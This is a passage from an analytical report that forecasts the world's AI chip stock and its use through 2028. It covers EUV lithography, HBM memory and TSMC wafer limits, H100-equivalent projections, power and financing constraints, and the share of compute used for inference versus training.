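ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV lithography machines. Patel calculated that producing a gigawatt of Rubin chips each year takes about three and a half of them. A gigawatt requires 55,000 N3 wafers with 20 EUV layers each, or 1.1 million passes through a machine, and the N5 and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it handles almost 600,000 passes a year.

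In March 2026, Patel estimated that fabs already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML could make about 70 more in 2026 and 80 in 2027, which would bring the total to 400 to 450. If all these machines made only AI chips and the memory for them, they could make enough for 115 to 130 gigawatts of data centers a year. The 70 gigawatts that Patel expects data centers to add in 2028 would use more than half of that capacity, leaving the rest for all the phones, PCs and ordinary servers that need EUV.

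By this arithmetic, the world should have enough EUV machines for AI in 2028 if other industries give up a large share of them. But TSMC can't easily use a machine in a memory fab, so one chipmaker can run short while another has spare capacity. Patel expects lithography to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029, after the cleanroom shortage eases.

Money isn't what limits the supply of machines, because three and a half of them cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for a gigawatt data center. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that when so much revenue depends on so little equipment, AI companies ought to be able to pay for a rapid expansion. Dylan Patel agreed that the incentive would eventually work, but expected it to take years to reach the suppliers at the far end of the supply chain.

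Each EUV machine contains about 18 very precise mirrors, made mainly by the German company Carl Zeiss. Patel thinks Zeiss has fewer than a thousand specialists who do this work. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes months. At the start of 2026, suppliers didn't believe they would need to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year. By August they had accepted that target for 2030. ASML announced in July that it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028. This may help, but a machine delivered that year would contribute few chips before 2029.

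### Packaging and memory

In March, Chiam and colleagues wrote that CoWoS packaging was tight but easing, and that N3 wafers were the more serious limit. On TSMC's July call, Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. These accounts may be compatible. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafer supply can use, so it plans the two together, and a burst of extra wafers would soon exceed what it can package.

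Packaging is easier to expand than wafer production, because the process is simpler and other companies can do it. Nvidia has used the packaging firm Amkor for some H200s, and Google and Amazon are beginning to use EMIB, Intel's alternative to CoWoS. Wei welcomed this competition in July, since TSMC can sell more wafers if other companies package them. A packaging shortage could delay many chips by months, but it is unlikely to determine how many exist in 2028.

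Memory is a tighter limit. At 170,000 memory wafers per gigawatt, the 33 gigawatts that N3 could supply at AI's 2027 share would need 5.6 million memory wafers a year. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and the version in Rubin takes nearly four times as much. Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM makes up about 9% of 2026 memory demand, measured in bits. At three to four times the area per bit, it would use roughly a quarter of memory wafers.

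Newer chips also need more HBM each. Rubin has 50% more than the first Blackwells, and Rubin Ultra, its planned successor, will have about four times as much as Rubin.

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. They started again only after prices soared, so Patel expects no meaningful new space for equipment until late 2027 or 2028. Micron has even bought a fab from a Taiwanese maker of older chips.

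Memory makers could also divert supply from phones and PCs. A 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free up memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand, according to Chiam and colleagues. But that figure is measured in gigabytes, and HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as the memory in consumer devices, so the freed wafers would yield HBM equal to only 20% to 27% of that demand. SemiAnalysis expects consumer shipments to fall by just 10% to 15% and thinks memory makers have already planned for a decline of that size.

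Memory makers have less reason to switch to HBM now that ordinary memory is about as profitable. AI chip designers will probably have to offer higher prices for HBM in their 2027 contracts. For the next year or so, extra N3 wafers would add fewer usable AI chips than you would expect from the 55,000-wafer figure, because many of the chips would have no HBM.

### Other factories

Samsung and Intel are the only other companies with comparable processes, and both are gaining some business. Samsung will make Tesla's next AI chips alongside TSMC, and it has begun supplying some of Nvidia's data center products. Intel has the backing of the US government. Wei argues that neither can take over quickly, because a customer needs about five years to learn a manufacturer's process, produce test chips and then wait for capacity. TSMC has an interest in saying this, but even if switching took half as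 long, a company that started now would get few chips from its new manufacturer before 2029.

Elon Musk's companies plan a fab called Terafab. Musk wants it to produce a million wafers a month, more than any existing fab can. Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanroom in a year or two but doubts that a newcomer could develop an advanced process quickly. A partnership might solve that problem. TSMC was discussing one in October, and 张 reports that Wei would agree only if TSMC operated the factory. The partnership would give TSMC the space it lacks, but TSMC would still have to find the machines to fill it.

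TSMC could also make AI chips in its older fabs, such as the 7-nanometre ones that produced Nvidia's A100. Patel thinks this could happen if computing power becomes valuable enough, but warns that the chips would perform much worse than their arithmetic speed suggests. Large models run on many chips at once, and passing data between chips is far slower than moving it within one. A modern model generating text at 100 tokens a second runs about 20 times better on Nvidia's Blackwell chips than on its older Hopper chips, a much bigger gap than the difference in their arithmetic speeds.

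But Hopper and Blackwell come from the same family of processes, so their example also shows how much engineers can gain from better design alone. A new chip designed for the old fabs could be far better than an A100. Patel replies that some of Rubin's improvements are impossible at 7 nanometres. TSMC also already uses some of the old fabs' capacity to support N5 and N3.

China's fabs can make 7-nanometre chips but have no EUV machines. They use an older type of lithography machine, also from ASML, which must expose the same layer several times to draw fine lines. Huawei makes up for some of the difference by joining two dies in one chip. Patel expects that by 2030 China will make the older machines entirely by itself and will have working EUV machines, but won't yet be able to produce those in quantity. That would be too late to add much to the world's supply in 2028.

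## How far will AI compute growth outrun wafer growth by 2028?

By the end of 2028, the world will probably have AI chips with the computing power of about 300 million H100s, 15 times as much as companies had bought by the end of 2025. A reasonable range is 150 million to 450 million. TSMC's capacity for its most advanced wafers will grow far more slowly, by about 1.8 times between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Most of the growth in computing power therefore has to come from making AI chips from a larger share of the wafers and getting more computing power from each wafer.

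### Three sources of growth

The computing power that chipmakers add in a year is the product of three factors:

**New compute = advanced wafers × AI's share of them × computing power per wafer**

TSMC expected demand for AI wafers to grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 1.8-fold a year, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Over roughly the same period, the total computing power of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Computing power per wafer must therefore have grown roughly 1.8-fold a year (3.3 ÷ 1.8).

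Little of the increase in AI wafers came from new factories. The chip industry association SEMI estimates that the industry's advanced capacity grew 15% in 2025 and expects it to grow about 14% a year through 2028. If capacity grew at a similar rate from 2022, AI's share of it must have grown almost 1.6-fold a year.

AI could raise its share so quickly because it started with very little. Even in 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production, by Epoch AI's estimate, though they used over 90% of the CoWoS packaging and HBM. AI has less room to grow than that 12% implies, because the newest AI chips need the newest processes, and AI already uses most of N3.

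### How many more wafers AI can get

AI's share of N3 wafers is expected to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, which would multiply the number it gets by 1.43. Going from 86% to 100% would multiply it by only 1.16. After that, AI can get more N3 wafers only if TSMC makes more.

TSMC's total output will keep growing. Its own growth rate implies that N2 capacity will rise from 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 290,000 at the end of 2028. If N3 capacity rises from 175,000 to 200,000 over the same period, the total would go from 275,000 to 490,000, or about 1.33 times a year. The N3 figure for 2028 is a guess, but even 250,000 wafers a month would raise the growth rate only to 1.4. SEMI's 14% is lower because it covers a much broader group of processes, with about four times the capacity of N3 and N2 combined.

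AI's 60% of N3 amounts to about 105,000 wafers a month. If we multiply that by 1.78 for two years of new capacity, and by 1.43 and 1.16 for AI's rising share, AI would get about 310,000 a month by the end of 2028. That would take all of N3 and nearly 40% of N2. Phone makers would lose a lot of capacity, but it's possible because TSMC is adding N2 capacity so quickly.

The supply of these wafers for AI could therefore keep growing about 1.7-fold a year for two more years, almost as fast as it has since 2022. The actual rate will be a little lower, because some of the N3 wafers will replace the N5 wafers that TSMC now uses for Blackwell. Once as many wafers as possible have shifted from phones and PCs to AI, the supply for AI can grow only as fast as TSMC's capacity.

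### What each wafer would have to deliver

The table shows how much computing power per wafer would have to rise each year to sustain three growth rates for AI compute. The highest is close to the growth of the total stock since 2022. The middle one is the growth in quarterly sales since 2024. The lowest is the rate Dean (2025) projected in *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027.

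| Growth in new compute | Gain per wafer needed in 2027 | Needed in 2028 | Needed once AI's share stops rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 times a year | 1.8 times | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 2.5 times a year | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2.25 times a year | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Nvidia's recent chips suggest a realistic growth rate for compute per wafer. Blackwell and Rubin both contain two very large dies, so any performance gain from one to the other comes mostly from more compute per wafer. Patel says that Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years. A GB200 counts as 2.5 H100e, so at that rate Rubin would count as 7.5 to 10, which is growth of 1.7 to 2 times a year. In April 2025, before Nvidia had released Rubin, Dean projected only 6 H100e, or about 1.5 times a year.

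A gain in compute per wafer of 1.5 to 2 times a year is enough for new compute to grow 2.5 times in 2027, and probably in 2028 as well. For new compute to grow 3.4 times in 2028, compute per wafer would have to more than double that year.

The generation after Rubin may increase compute per wafer by less. Nvidia plans to double the number of compute dies in each chip for Rubin Ultra, so much of the chip's extra computing power will come from using more silicon. Rubin Ultra may fit more computing into a rack, but TSMC will get fewer chips from each wafer. The average chip will still improve in 2028, because Rubin will make up a larger share of Nvidia's sales.

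Google's TPU v7 and v8 both use N3, so the v8 gains little from a better manufacturing process. But CRN reported that Broadcom's chief executive told investors one version, the TPU 8i, matches or beats Rubin. A v7 counts as 2.3 H100e, so the 8i would be at least three times as powerful as the v7 if he meant arithmetic speed. However, Broadcom makes the chip for Google, and he may have meant its speed at running models, which also depends on memory. The average TPU is improving but is still much closer to the v7 than to Rubin. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, or 2.5 H100e each. That average was about 20% higher than in the previous quarter.

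### How the AI 2027 forecast has done

Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI compute would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. He multiplied the growth rate of the total area of AI chips that factories produce by the growth rate of computing power per square millimetre.

Dean used Epoch AI's historical trend of 1.35 times a year for growth in computing power per unit of chip area. Dean assumed that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be the main limits on growth in chip area. TSMC and SK Hynix were planning to grow about 1.6 times a year, but they had expanded about 2.5-fold in 2024, so Dean expected them to manage about 2 times a year. Dean reduced this to 1.65 because newer chips are harder to package and their memory is harder to make. Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives growth in total computing power of about 2.2 times a year. Dean raised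 the final figure slightly to account for a wave of specialised inference chips expected in 2027.

| End of year | Dean's forecast | Chips sold, by current estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 53 million (extrapolated) |
| 2027 | 100 million | 136 million (extrapolated) |

Dean's forecast was slightly too high for the end of 2024 but too low for the end of 2025, because Dean expected the stock to double that year and it roughly tripled. The extrapolated figures assume that sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year, but the forecast for 2027 looks low even without that growth. If sales stayed at the level projected for the last quarter of 2026, the stock would still reach 98 million by the end of 2027.

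Dean also underestimated the growth of the leading company's computing power, though by less. Dean forecast that it would grow 3.4 times a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew 4.5 times in a year, from 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) shows an even lower estimate, 64.8 million H100e. That is only 12 million above the stock projected for the end of 2026, or about three months of sales, so sales would have to collapse for it to be right. The estimate isn't strong evidence, because only three people have contributed forecasts.

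Dean was partly wrong about what would limit chip production, which matters for 2028. Dean thought that AI would use at most about 40% of TSMC's N5 and N3 capacity by 2027, and that wafers were therefore very unlikely to limit production before then. But N3 wafers were already scarce in 2026. Packaging, which Dean expected to limit production, has expanded faster than forecast. TSMC now expects its CoWoS packaging capacity to grow more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027.

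Dean expected wafers to become the limit eventually, so the forecast has annual growth in chip production slowing from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold after 2027. Extending the 2.25-fold growth rate for another year gives about 230 million H100e at the end of 2028, but this leaves out the slowdown. At the slower rate, factories would add about 100 million H100e in 2028, for a total of about 200 million.

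### Projecting the stock to 2028

If the total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 grows 3.4-fold each year, it will reach about 790 million by the end of 2028. This is the simplest projection, but that pace can't last if sales grow only 2.5-fold a year. Chipmakers would then sell 33 million H100e in 2026, 83 million in 2027 and 207 million in 2028, bringing the total to about 340 million.

Patel's forecast lets us check this without relying on past growth. In August, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that data centers would add about 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. He called 80 gigawatts the upper bound for 2028.

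The three years add up to 150 gigawatts, but Patel also agreed when the host put the world total at over 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028. For both figures to be right, about 50 gigawatts must have been running by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures suggest the 20 million H100e sold by then would need only about 27 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Patel may be including older chips that Epoch AI doesn't count, or he may have been speaking loosely. The discrepancy makes little difference to computing power, because 25 gigawatts of older chips such as the A100 would add only about 10 million H100e.

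How many H100e each new gigawatt adds depends on which chips it powers. A gigawatt can power enough GB200s to provide 1.2 million H100e. It could instead power about 350,000 Rubins, which would provide 2.8 million H100e if each Rubin counts as 8, near the middle of the range above. The table assumes that data centers install Blackwell-class chips in 2026, an even mix of Blackwell-class and Rubin-class chips in 2027, and Rubin-class chips in 2028.

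| Year | Gigawatts added | H100e per gigawatt | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 1.2 million | 36 million |
| 2027 | 50 | 2.0 million | 100 million |
| 2028 | 70 | 2.8 million | 196 million |

Adding the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 brings the total to about 350 million. The total falls to about 290 million if Rubin counts as 6 H100e and rises to 420 million if it counts as 10. The figure for 2026 is close to the 33 million from the sales trend, so the conversion seems about right.

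The wafer estimates suggest that 70 gigawatts in 2028 is slightly too high. At 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, 310,000 wafers a month would supply about 68 gigawatts a year. But TSMC would reach that rate only at the end of 2028, too late for those wafers to become working chips that year. Earlier, when wafers could still become working chips in 2028, AI's supply would be more like 200,000 to 270,000 a month, enough for 44 to 59 gigawatts.

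Other factories could make up part of the difference. TSMC will still make some AI chips on N5, and Patel expects Chinese factories to supply 5 to 10 gigawatts in 2028. However, he estimates that 50 gigawatts of mostly Chinese chips in 2029 would be equivalent to only about 20 gigawatts of American ones. If the world adds the equivalent of 55 gigawatts of Rubins in 2028, the total stock comes to about 310 million H100e.

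### Will electricity or money run out first?

Chips are currently the tightest limit. In March, Patel said Google was filling some of its data centers with Nvidia chips because it couldn't get enough TPUs. Rental prices also suggest a general shortage. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, but some AI companies had agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour to rent H100s for two or three years, even though the chips were already about two years old.

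Chips should remain the tightest limit through 2027, because chip factories take longer to build than data centers. According to an Epoch AI analysis, a typical large data center takes one to two years to build, and the very largest ones and their power plants take two to three. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, and building a new one takes four to five, including permits.

The same analysis argued that these delays would soon slow AI's growth. Investors want to see a return before they pay for the next expansion, and each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait. By its estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive in about 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend would suggest.

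No such slowdown was visible in 2025, when the world's stock of AI compute tripled, perhaps partly because investors soon saw evidence of demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But the argument for a slowdown may apply more strongly to 2028, when each expansion will cost trillions of dollars.

About 70% of new AI computing, measured in watts, is in the United States. If that continues, Patel's forecast implies about 56 gigawatts of new US demand in 2026 and 2027, and another 49 gigawatts in 2028. Dean expected total US generating capacity to grow by about 70 gigawatts between April 2025 and the end of 2027, so AI would need most of that new capacity.

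Companies are trying to secure power years ahead. Google has paid deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029, and Patel says some people now buy turbines just to resell them. He still considers power an easier problem than chips, because power plants and data centers are much simpler to build than chip factories.

Local opposition could make data centers harder to build. Patel mentioned a data center ban in New York, moratoriums in Texas and a proposal in Ohio to make developers pay their neighbours' property taxes. Companies can build elsewhere, but that costs more and takes longer. Electricity shortages could therefore delay a good part of the 2028 additions until 2029, but they seem unlikely to halve them.

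At about $50 billion per gigawatt, 70 gigawatts would cost $3.5 trillion. Patel puts total investment in 2028 at $3 trillion to $4 trillion, including power plants and data centers for later years, compared with a little over $1 trillion in 2026. Finding that much money is the problem, although the growth rate isn't unusual for the industry. The largest data center operators have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year, and going from $1 trillion to $3 trillion in two years takes 73% a year.

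Until recently, the big technology companies paid for most of their construction from their own profits, but that is becoming impossible. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis expects the industry to invest $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029 and borrow about $5 trillion of it.

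Borrowing on that scale would probably raise interest rates. Meta has recently paid 5% to 6% to borrow, and Patel thinks it would happily pay 8% because it expects high returns from the computing power. Higher rates would hurt other companies, banks and indebted governments, which could increase political opposition to AI.

New lenders are already appearing. CRN reports that Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion is for one gigawatt. At that price, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion, so most of the money may still depend on investors' confidence over the next two years.

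A loss of confidence would reduce the 2028 stock of AI chips more than an electricity shortage would. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, companies would buy about 43 million H100e in 2027 and 56 million in 2028, bringing the stock to only about 150 million.

Cost also rules out the projection of 790 million H100e. Reaching it would mean adding about 555 million in 2028 alone. Even if each gigawatt could power 2.8 million H100e, the added compute would need about 200 gigawatts and cost $10 trillion, almost a tenth of the world's yearly economic output. TSMC could supply less than a third of the wafers needed.

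### A range for 2028

| Estimate | Stock at the end of 2028 | Growth per year from 2025 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 150 million H100e | 2.0 times | Spending on chips stops growing after 2026 |
| Middle | 300 million | 2.5 times | Wafers limit new chips in 2028 to about 55 gigawatts |
| High | 450 million | 2.8 times | Data centers add 80 gigawatts in 2028, and Rubin counts as 10 H100e |

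The middle estimate is a little below both the sales trend and Patel's forecast, because TSMC probably can't supply enough wafers in time to meet either. Dean's 200 million, with slower growth after 2027, falls between the low and middle estimates, but it deserves less weight because production is already ahead of Dean's forecast.

The low estimate is also close to what the world would have if a war over Taiwan stopped new supply at the end of 2027. Patel's forecast puts that total at about 156 million H100e. If supply stopped earlier, the total would be lower.

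In the middle case, about 15% of the chip stock would still be waiting for installation at the end of 2028 if installation takes one quarter, and nearly 30% if it takes two. That would leave roughly 215 million to 255 million H100e in operation.

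## How much of the compute will run models rather than train them?

By the end of 2028, about 45% of the AI chips in operation could be running AI workers, with a reasonable range of 25% to 70%. The leading developers now use about 40% of their computing power to serve customers and most of the rest for experiments. Forecasters disagree about whether the share serving customers will rise or fall. The estimate also depends on how everyone else uses AI chips, since the leading developers may account for less than half of the total.

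### How developers divide their chips

Developers rarely publish how they divide their chips, so most estimates start from reported spending. When Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could sustain 7 million workers, it assumed that 44% of the company's chips, or about 480,000 H100e out of 1.1 million, were running models for users. In September 2026, Epoch AI described OpenAI's 2025 split between R&D and running models for users as roughly even, with a larger share going to R&D in 2024.

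| Developer | Period | Share of compute used for inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 31% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 44% to 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 40% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | Under 33% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | 21% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 5% |

The 2024 figure comes from Epoch AI's spending data: $1.8 billion on inference, $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research. Epoch AI also compiled the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax had revenue of only $53 million and Z.ai only $27 million in the periods covered, so these two companies had few customers to serve and are a poor guide to 2028.

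Anthropic's latest figure comes from its October IPO filing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill went to serving customers. That spending, under $3 billion, supported $16.3 billion of revenue. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), revenue was 14 times the previous year's, while the compute bill grew less than fourfold. A developer can therefore sell far more AI work without giving inference a larger share of its chips.

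Patel gave a similar breakdown of the leading developers' compute in August: 50% for research (testing new designs, data and training methods), 10% for developing the models they release, and 40% for inference. By his account, the first and largest stage of training Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, while the company had more than a gigawatt.

These shares depend on which chips count as the developer's. If half of OpenAI's own chips ran models for users, adding the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models could raise the inference share to 60%. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to run its models, so Anthropic's figures already include them.

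### The argument for an even split

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (Ege Erdil, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect spending on training and inference to be similar. Erdil started from the apparent coincidence that a year of inference at OpenAI took about as much computing as training a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Developers were training models on about 10 trillion tokens, and each token takes about three times as much computing in training as in inference.

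Erdil's explanation was that developers can substitute training compute for inference compute, and vice versa. They can train a small model on more data, which gives the same quality with less compute to run it. Or they can train less and have a weaker model try each problem several times. As a rule of thumb, a developer who uses ten times as much compute for training can use a tenth as much for inference.

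Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. Increasing training to 10 units would reduce the inference compute needed to 10 units, so the total would fall from 101 to 20 with no loss of quality. Similarly, a developer that uses too much compute for training could reduce its total by training less and using more for inference.

The rule of thumb doesn't have to be exact. If increasing training by β factors of ten saves α factors of ten of inference, the cheapest split is:

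**Training's share = α ÷ (α + β)**

If ten times as much training compute cut the compute needed for inference a hundredfold, α would be 2 and β would be 1, so training should get two thirds of the total. One use should get ten times as much compute as the other only if α were ten times β or a tenth of it. Erdil found no evidence for a trade-off that lopsided.

Erdil acknowledged that the argument has a limit, because inference can keep growing with demand once developers have used every known way to make models cheap to run. They have already used some of them. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* notes that developers consistently make models smaller, and train them on more data, than they would if they only wanted to minimise the cost of training.

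A bigger problem is that the theory covers only the training of the model that customers use. In Patel's breakdown, this training takes 10% of the compute, while inference takes 40%. Epoch AI also finds that final training runs are a small fraction of R&D spending. Most R&D compute goes to experiments that improve later models, and Erdil's formula doesn't include them. The overall split between training and running models has been fairly even, but the theory's explanation is not the main reason.

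### Will inference take over?

Many industry forecasters expect inference to account for most AI computing. The consulting firm Deloitte predicted that its share would reach two thirds in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. Deloitte took these figures from a forecast, rather than from measurements, that Rodrigo Liang published in a January 2025 article. Liang co-founded SambaNova, which sells chips for inference.

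The reasoning behind them is sensible, though. A developer trains a model once but runs it many times. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, the study that Erdil built on, found that running a model once takes roughly the square root of the computing needed to train it. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need about 10^13 FLOP per run, so ten trillion runs would take as much computing as the training. A request to a model that reasons at length takes more than 100 times as much computing as a simple request, according to an estimate that Deloitte quotes.

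Inference is also very profitable. An investor quoted by R&D World expects it to increasingly dominate Anthropic's business by 2028, and cites reports that Anthropic keeps as much as 85% of inference revenue after paying to run the models.

Patel draws the opposite conclusion from the same profits. If $10 spent on inference brings in $50, a developer can pay for all its computing by using a fifth of it to serve customers. If the $10 brings in $100, a tenth is enough. The developer can then sell more AI work or do more research. Patel thinks the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic will choose research because a better model will be worth more than this year's profit.

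OpenAI plans to spend most of its compute budget on R&D. Early in 2026, it expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, with nearly $440 billion of that, or 66%, going to training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. For 2028, it expected to spend $121 billion on computing for research, according to OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic's Finances Ahead of Their IPOs*. At $10 million to $15 million a megawatt, that would pay for 8 to 12 gigawatts. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's plan as centred on using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

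Shareholders might object to a developer giving up revenue to train models. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, imagined a developer with 20 gigawatts at the end of 2027 that moves 10% of its computing from inference to training. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, the developer would give up $200 billion a year. Shareholders' objections may have little effect at Anthropic, because special shares let the founders keep control.

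Anthropic still can't neglect its customers. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has promised to buy about $800 billion of computing, while its customers can leave at any time.

Dylan Patel believes the move toward R&D had already begun by August, because Anthropic kept adding chips while its revenue growth levelled off. But weaker demand would produce the same pattern, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had lost ground to OpenAI's over the summer. According to the research firm Sacra, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its compute bill also fell, from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, and the company blamed this mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

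The industry forecasts and Patel's breakdown may both be roughly right, because they cover different chips. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers used about 38% of the chips in operation. If they ran models for users on 40% of theirs, everyone else would have to use 83% of their chips for inference to bring the world's inference share to two thirds. This is plausible, since most other companies train few large models. But as the leading developers acquire more of the world's chips, their preference for R&D will pull that share down.

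### Work that counts as both

AI workers can do R&D, and a chip used for training can spend most of its time running a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each attempt is ordinary inference. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

If a developer generates ten attempts and learns from only one, generating the attempts takes 10 units of computing and learning takes 3, so 77% of the computing counted as training goes to running the model. Patel expects most of the leading developers' computing to go to this kind of training, which brings in no revenue.

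Nobody outside the developers knows how much computing this takes. Deloitte repeats an estimate that all training after a model's first stage takes 30 times as much computing as the first stage. Patel says reinforcement learning for Mythos used less power at any one time than the first stage did.

The results of these practice attempts are useful only for training, so the attempts don't count as labour. But the chips are already set up to run models, so a developer could easily switch them to running AI workers if it was willing to delay its next model.

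AI workers that write code, design experiments and analyse results for their own developer count as labour, although their computing appears in the accounts as R&D. This use may grow quickly. Patel says OpenAI reserves some of its fastest service's capacity for its own staff because it gets more value from using that capacity than from selling it. The share of computing that serves customers could therefore fall while the number of AI workers rises.

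### Chips outside the leading developers

Most other AI chips also run models, but many of those models could never replace a worker, such as those that choose posts and advertisements. The models behind Instagram's feed are large transformers, the same type of neural network as a language model, and are very good at keeping people on the site.

Epoch AI's figures give a rough minimum for this use. Meta had perhaps 1.8 million H100e running at the end of 2025 and used half of them, or 0.9 million, for recommendations. Google had about 4 million running, half of them outside its cloud business. Those 2 million had to cover Google's own products and most of the work of its AI developer, DeepMind. DeepMind used about 1.6 million in total, including some from the cloud half, which leaves at least 0.4 million for the other products. Together, the two companies used at least 1.3 million H100e,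 or 8% of the chips running worldwide, for work other than leading AI models.

Some of the remaining outside chips run systems for images, sound, biology and robotics. Others already run AI workers, such as a downloadable model that a company uses to write software without any involvement from the leading developers.

These outside uses will probably shrink as a share of the total. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing and grow a third faster each year than the world as a whole. After three years, they would have 47%. Patel's forecast gives a similar share, about 44% of the stock at the end of 2028, if the two companies take 30% of the computing added in 2026, 45% in 2027 and 50% in 2028. The five leading developers, which also include Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, might then use about 60%.

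### Could AI workers outbid everyone else?

Capable AI workers could earn enough for their developers to outbid every other user of chips. By Dwarkesh Patel's rough guess, if a gigawatt of computing sustained a million AI office workers at $100,000 each, they would earn $100 billion a year, about seven to ten times what the computing costs.

One reply is that most chips aren't for sale at any given time. Cloud companies usually sign up a customer before they build a data center, because lenders want to see the contract. SpaceX and Meta are exceptions, since both can afford to build first and decide later whether to use the chips or rent them out. SpaceX has already rented some to Anthropic and Google at well above the usual price. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing, about half its compute bill for the third quarter, so companies are already outbidding others for the chips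 that are available.

Existing contracts can delay a shift of chips to AI workers but not prevent it. Some companies with long contracts could rent their chips to a higher bidder and keep the profit. The stock of chips is also growing so quickly that about half of those in existence at the end of 2028 will be less than a year old. But buyers will have claimed many of those new chips in 2027. AI workers could change who gets them if they became good enough early in 2027, but if that happened in mid-2028, most of the effect would come after the end of the year.

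Slow adoption by customers is a harder problem. A developer can't use its AI workers' earnings to pay for chips until other companies hire the workers, and those companies need time to test them, change how they operate and sign contracts. The developer could borrow against future revenue or use the workers for its own research, but neither would pay for most of the world's chips within a few months.

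The price of AI labour would also fall as more of it became available. Dylan Patel makes this point about software engineers, who would cost less if there were a million more of them. Each extra gigawatt of AI workers would earn less than the one before, so the developer would stop bidding for chips before it had them all. Meta would probably be among the last to sell, because the chips it uses for recommendations support the advertising business that funds the rest of the company.

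For the reasons Patel gives, even a developer that won every auction would keep a large share of its chips for training and experiments instead of running workers on all of them.

### A range for 2028

Owners could run AI workers on almost every chip. The percentages are judgements, based on the evidence above, about what owners are likely to choose if the workers are capable enough to be worth hiring.

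| Estimate | Leading developers (60% of chips) | Everyone else (40%) | All chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 46% |
| High | 70% | 75% | 72% |

In the middle estimate, the leading developers use about a third of their chips to serve customers, as OpenAI's spending plans imply, and another sixth to run AI workers that do research. On the world's other chips, AI workers take over some cloud capacity but little of the computing used for advertising. The overall share hardly depends on how many chips the leading developers acquire. It would be 44% if they had 40% of the world's chips and 48% if they had 80%.

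The low estimate assumes that the developers keep moving chips into training and that contracts protect most other uses. The high estimate requires that AI workers become capable by early 2027, in time to displace other uses, and that they do much of the developers' own research.

If 215 million to 255 million H100e are running at the end of 2028, a 45% share for AI workers would be about 97 million to 115 million H100e.

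## Is an H100 equal to a human brain?

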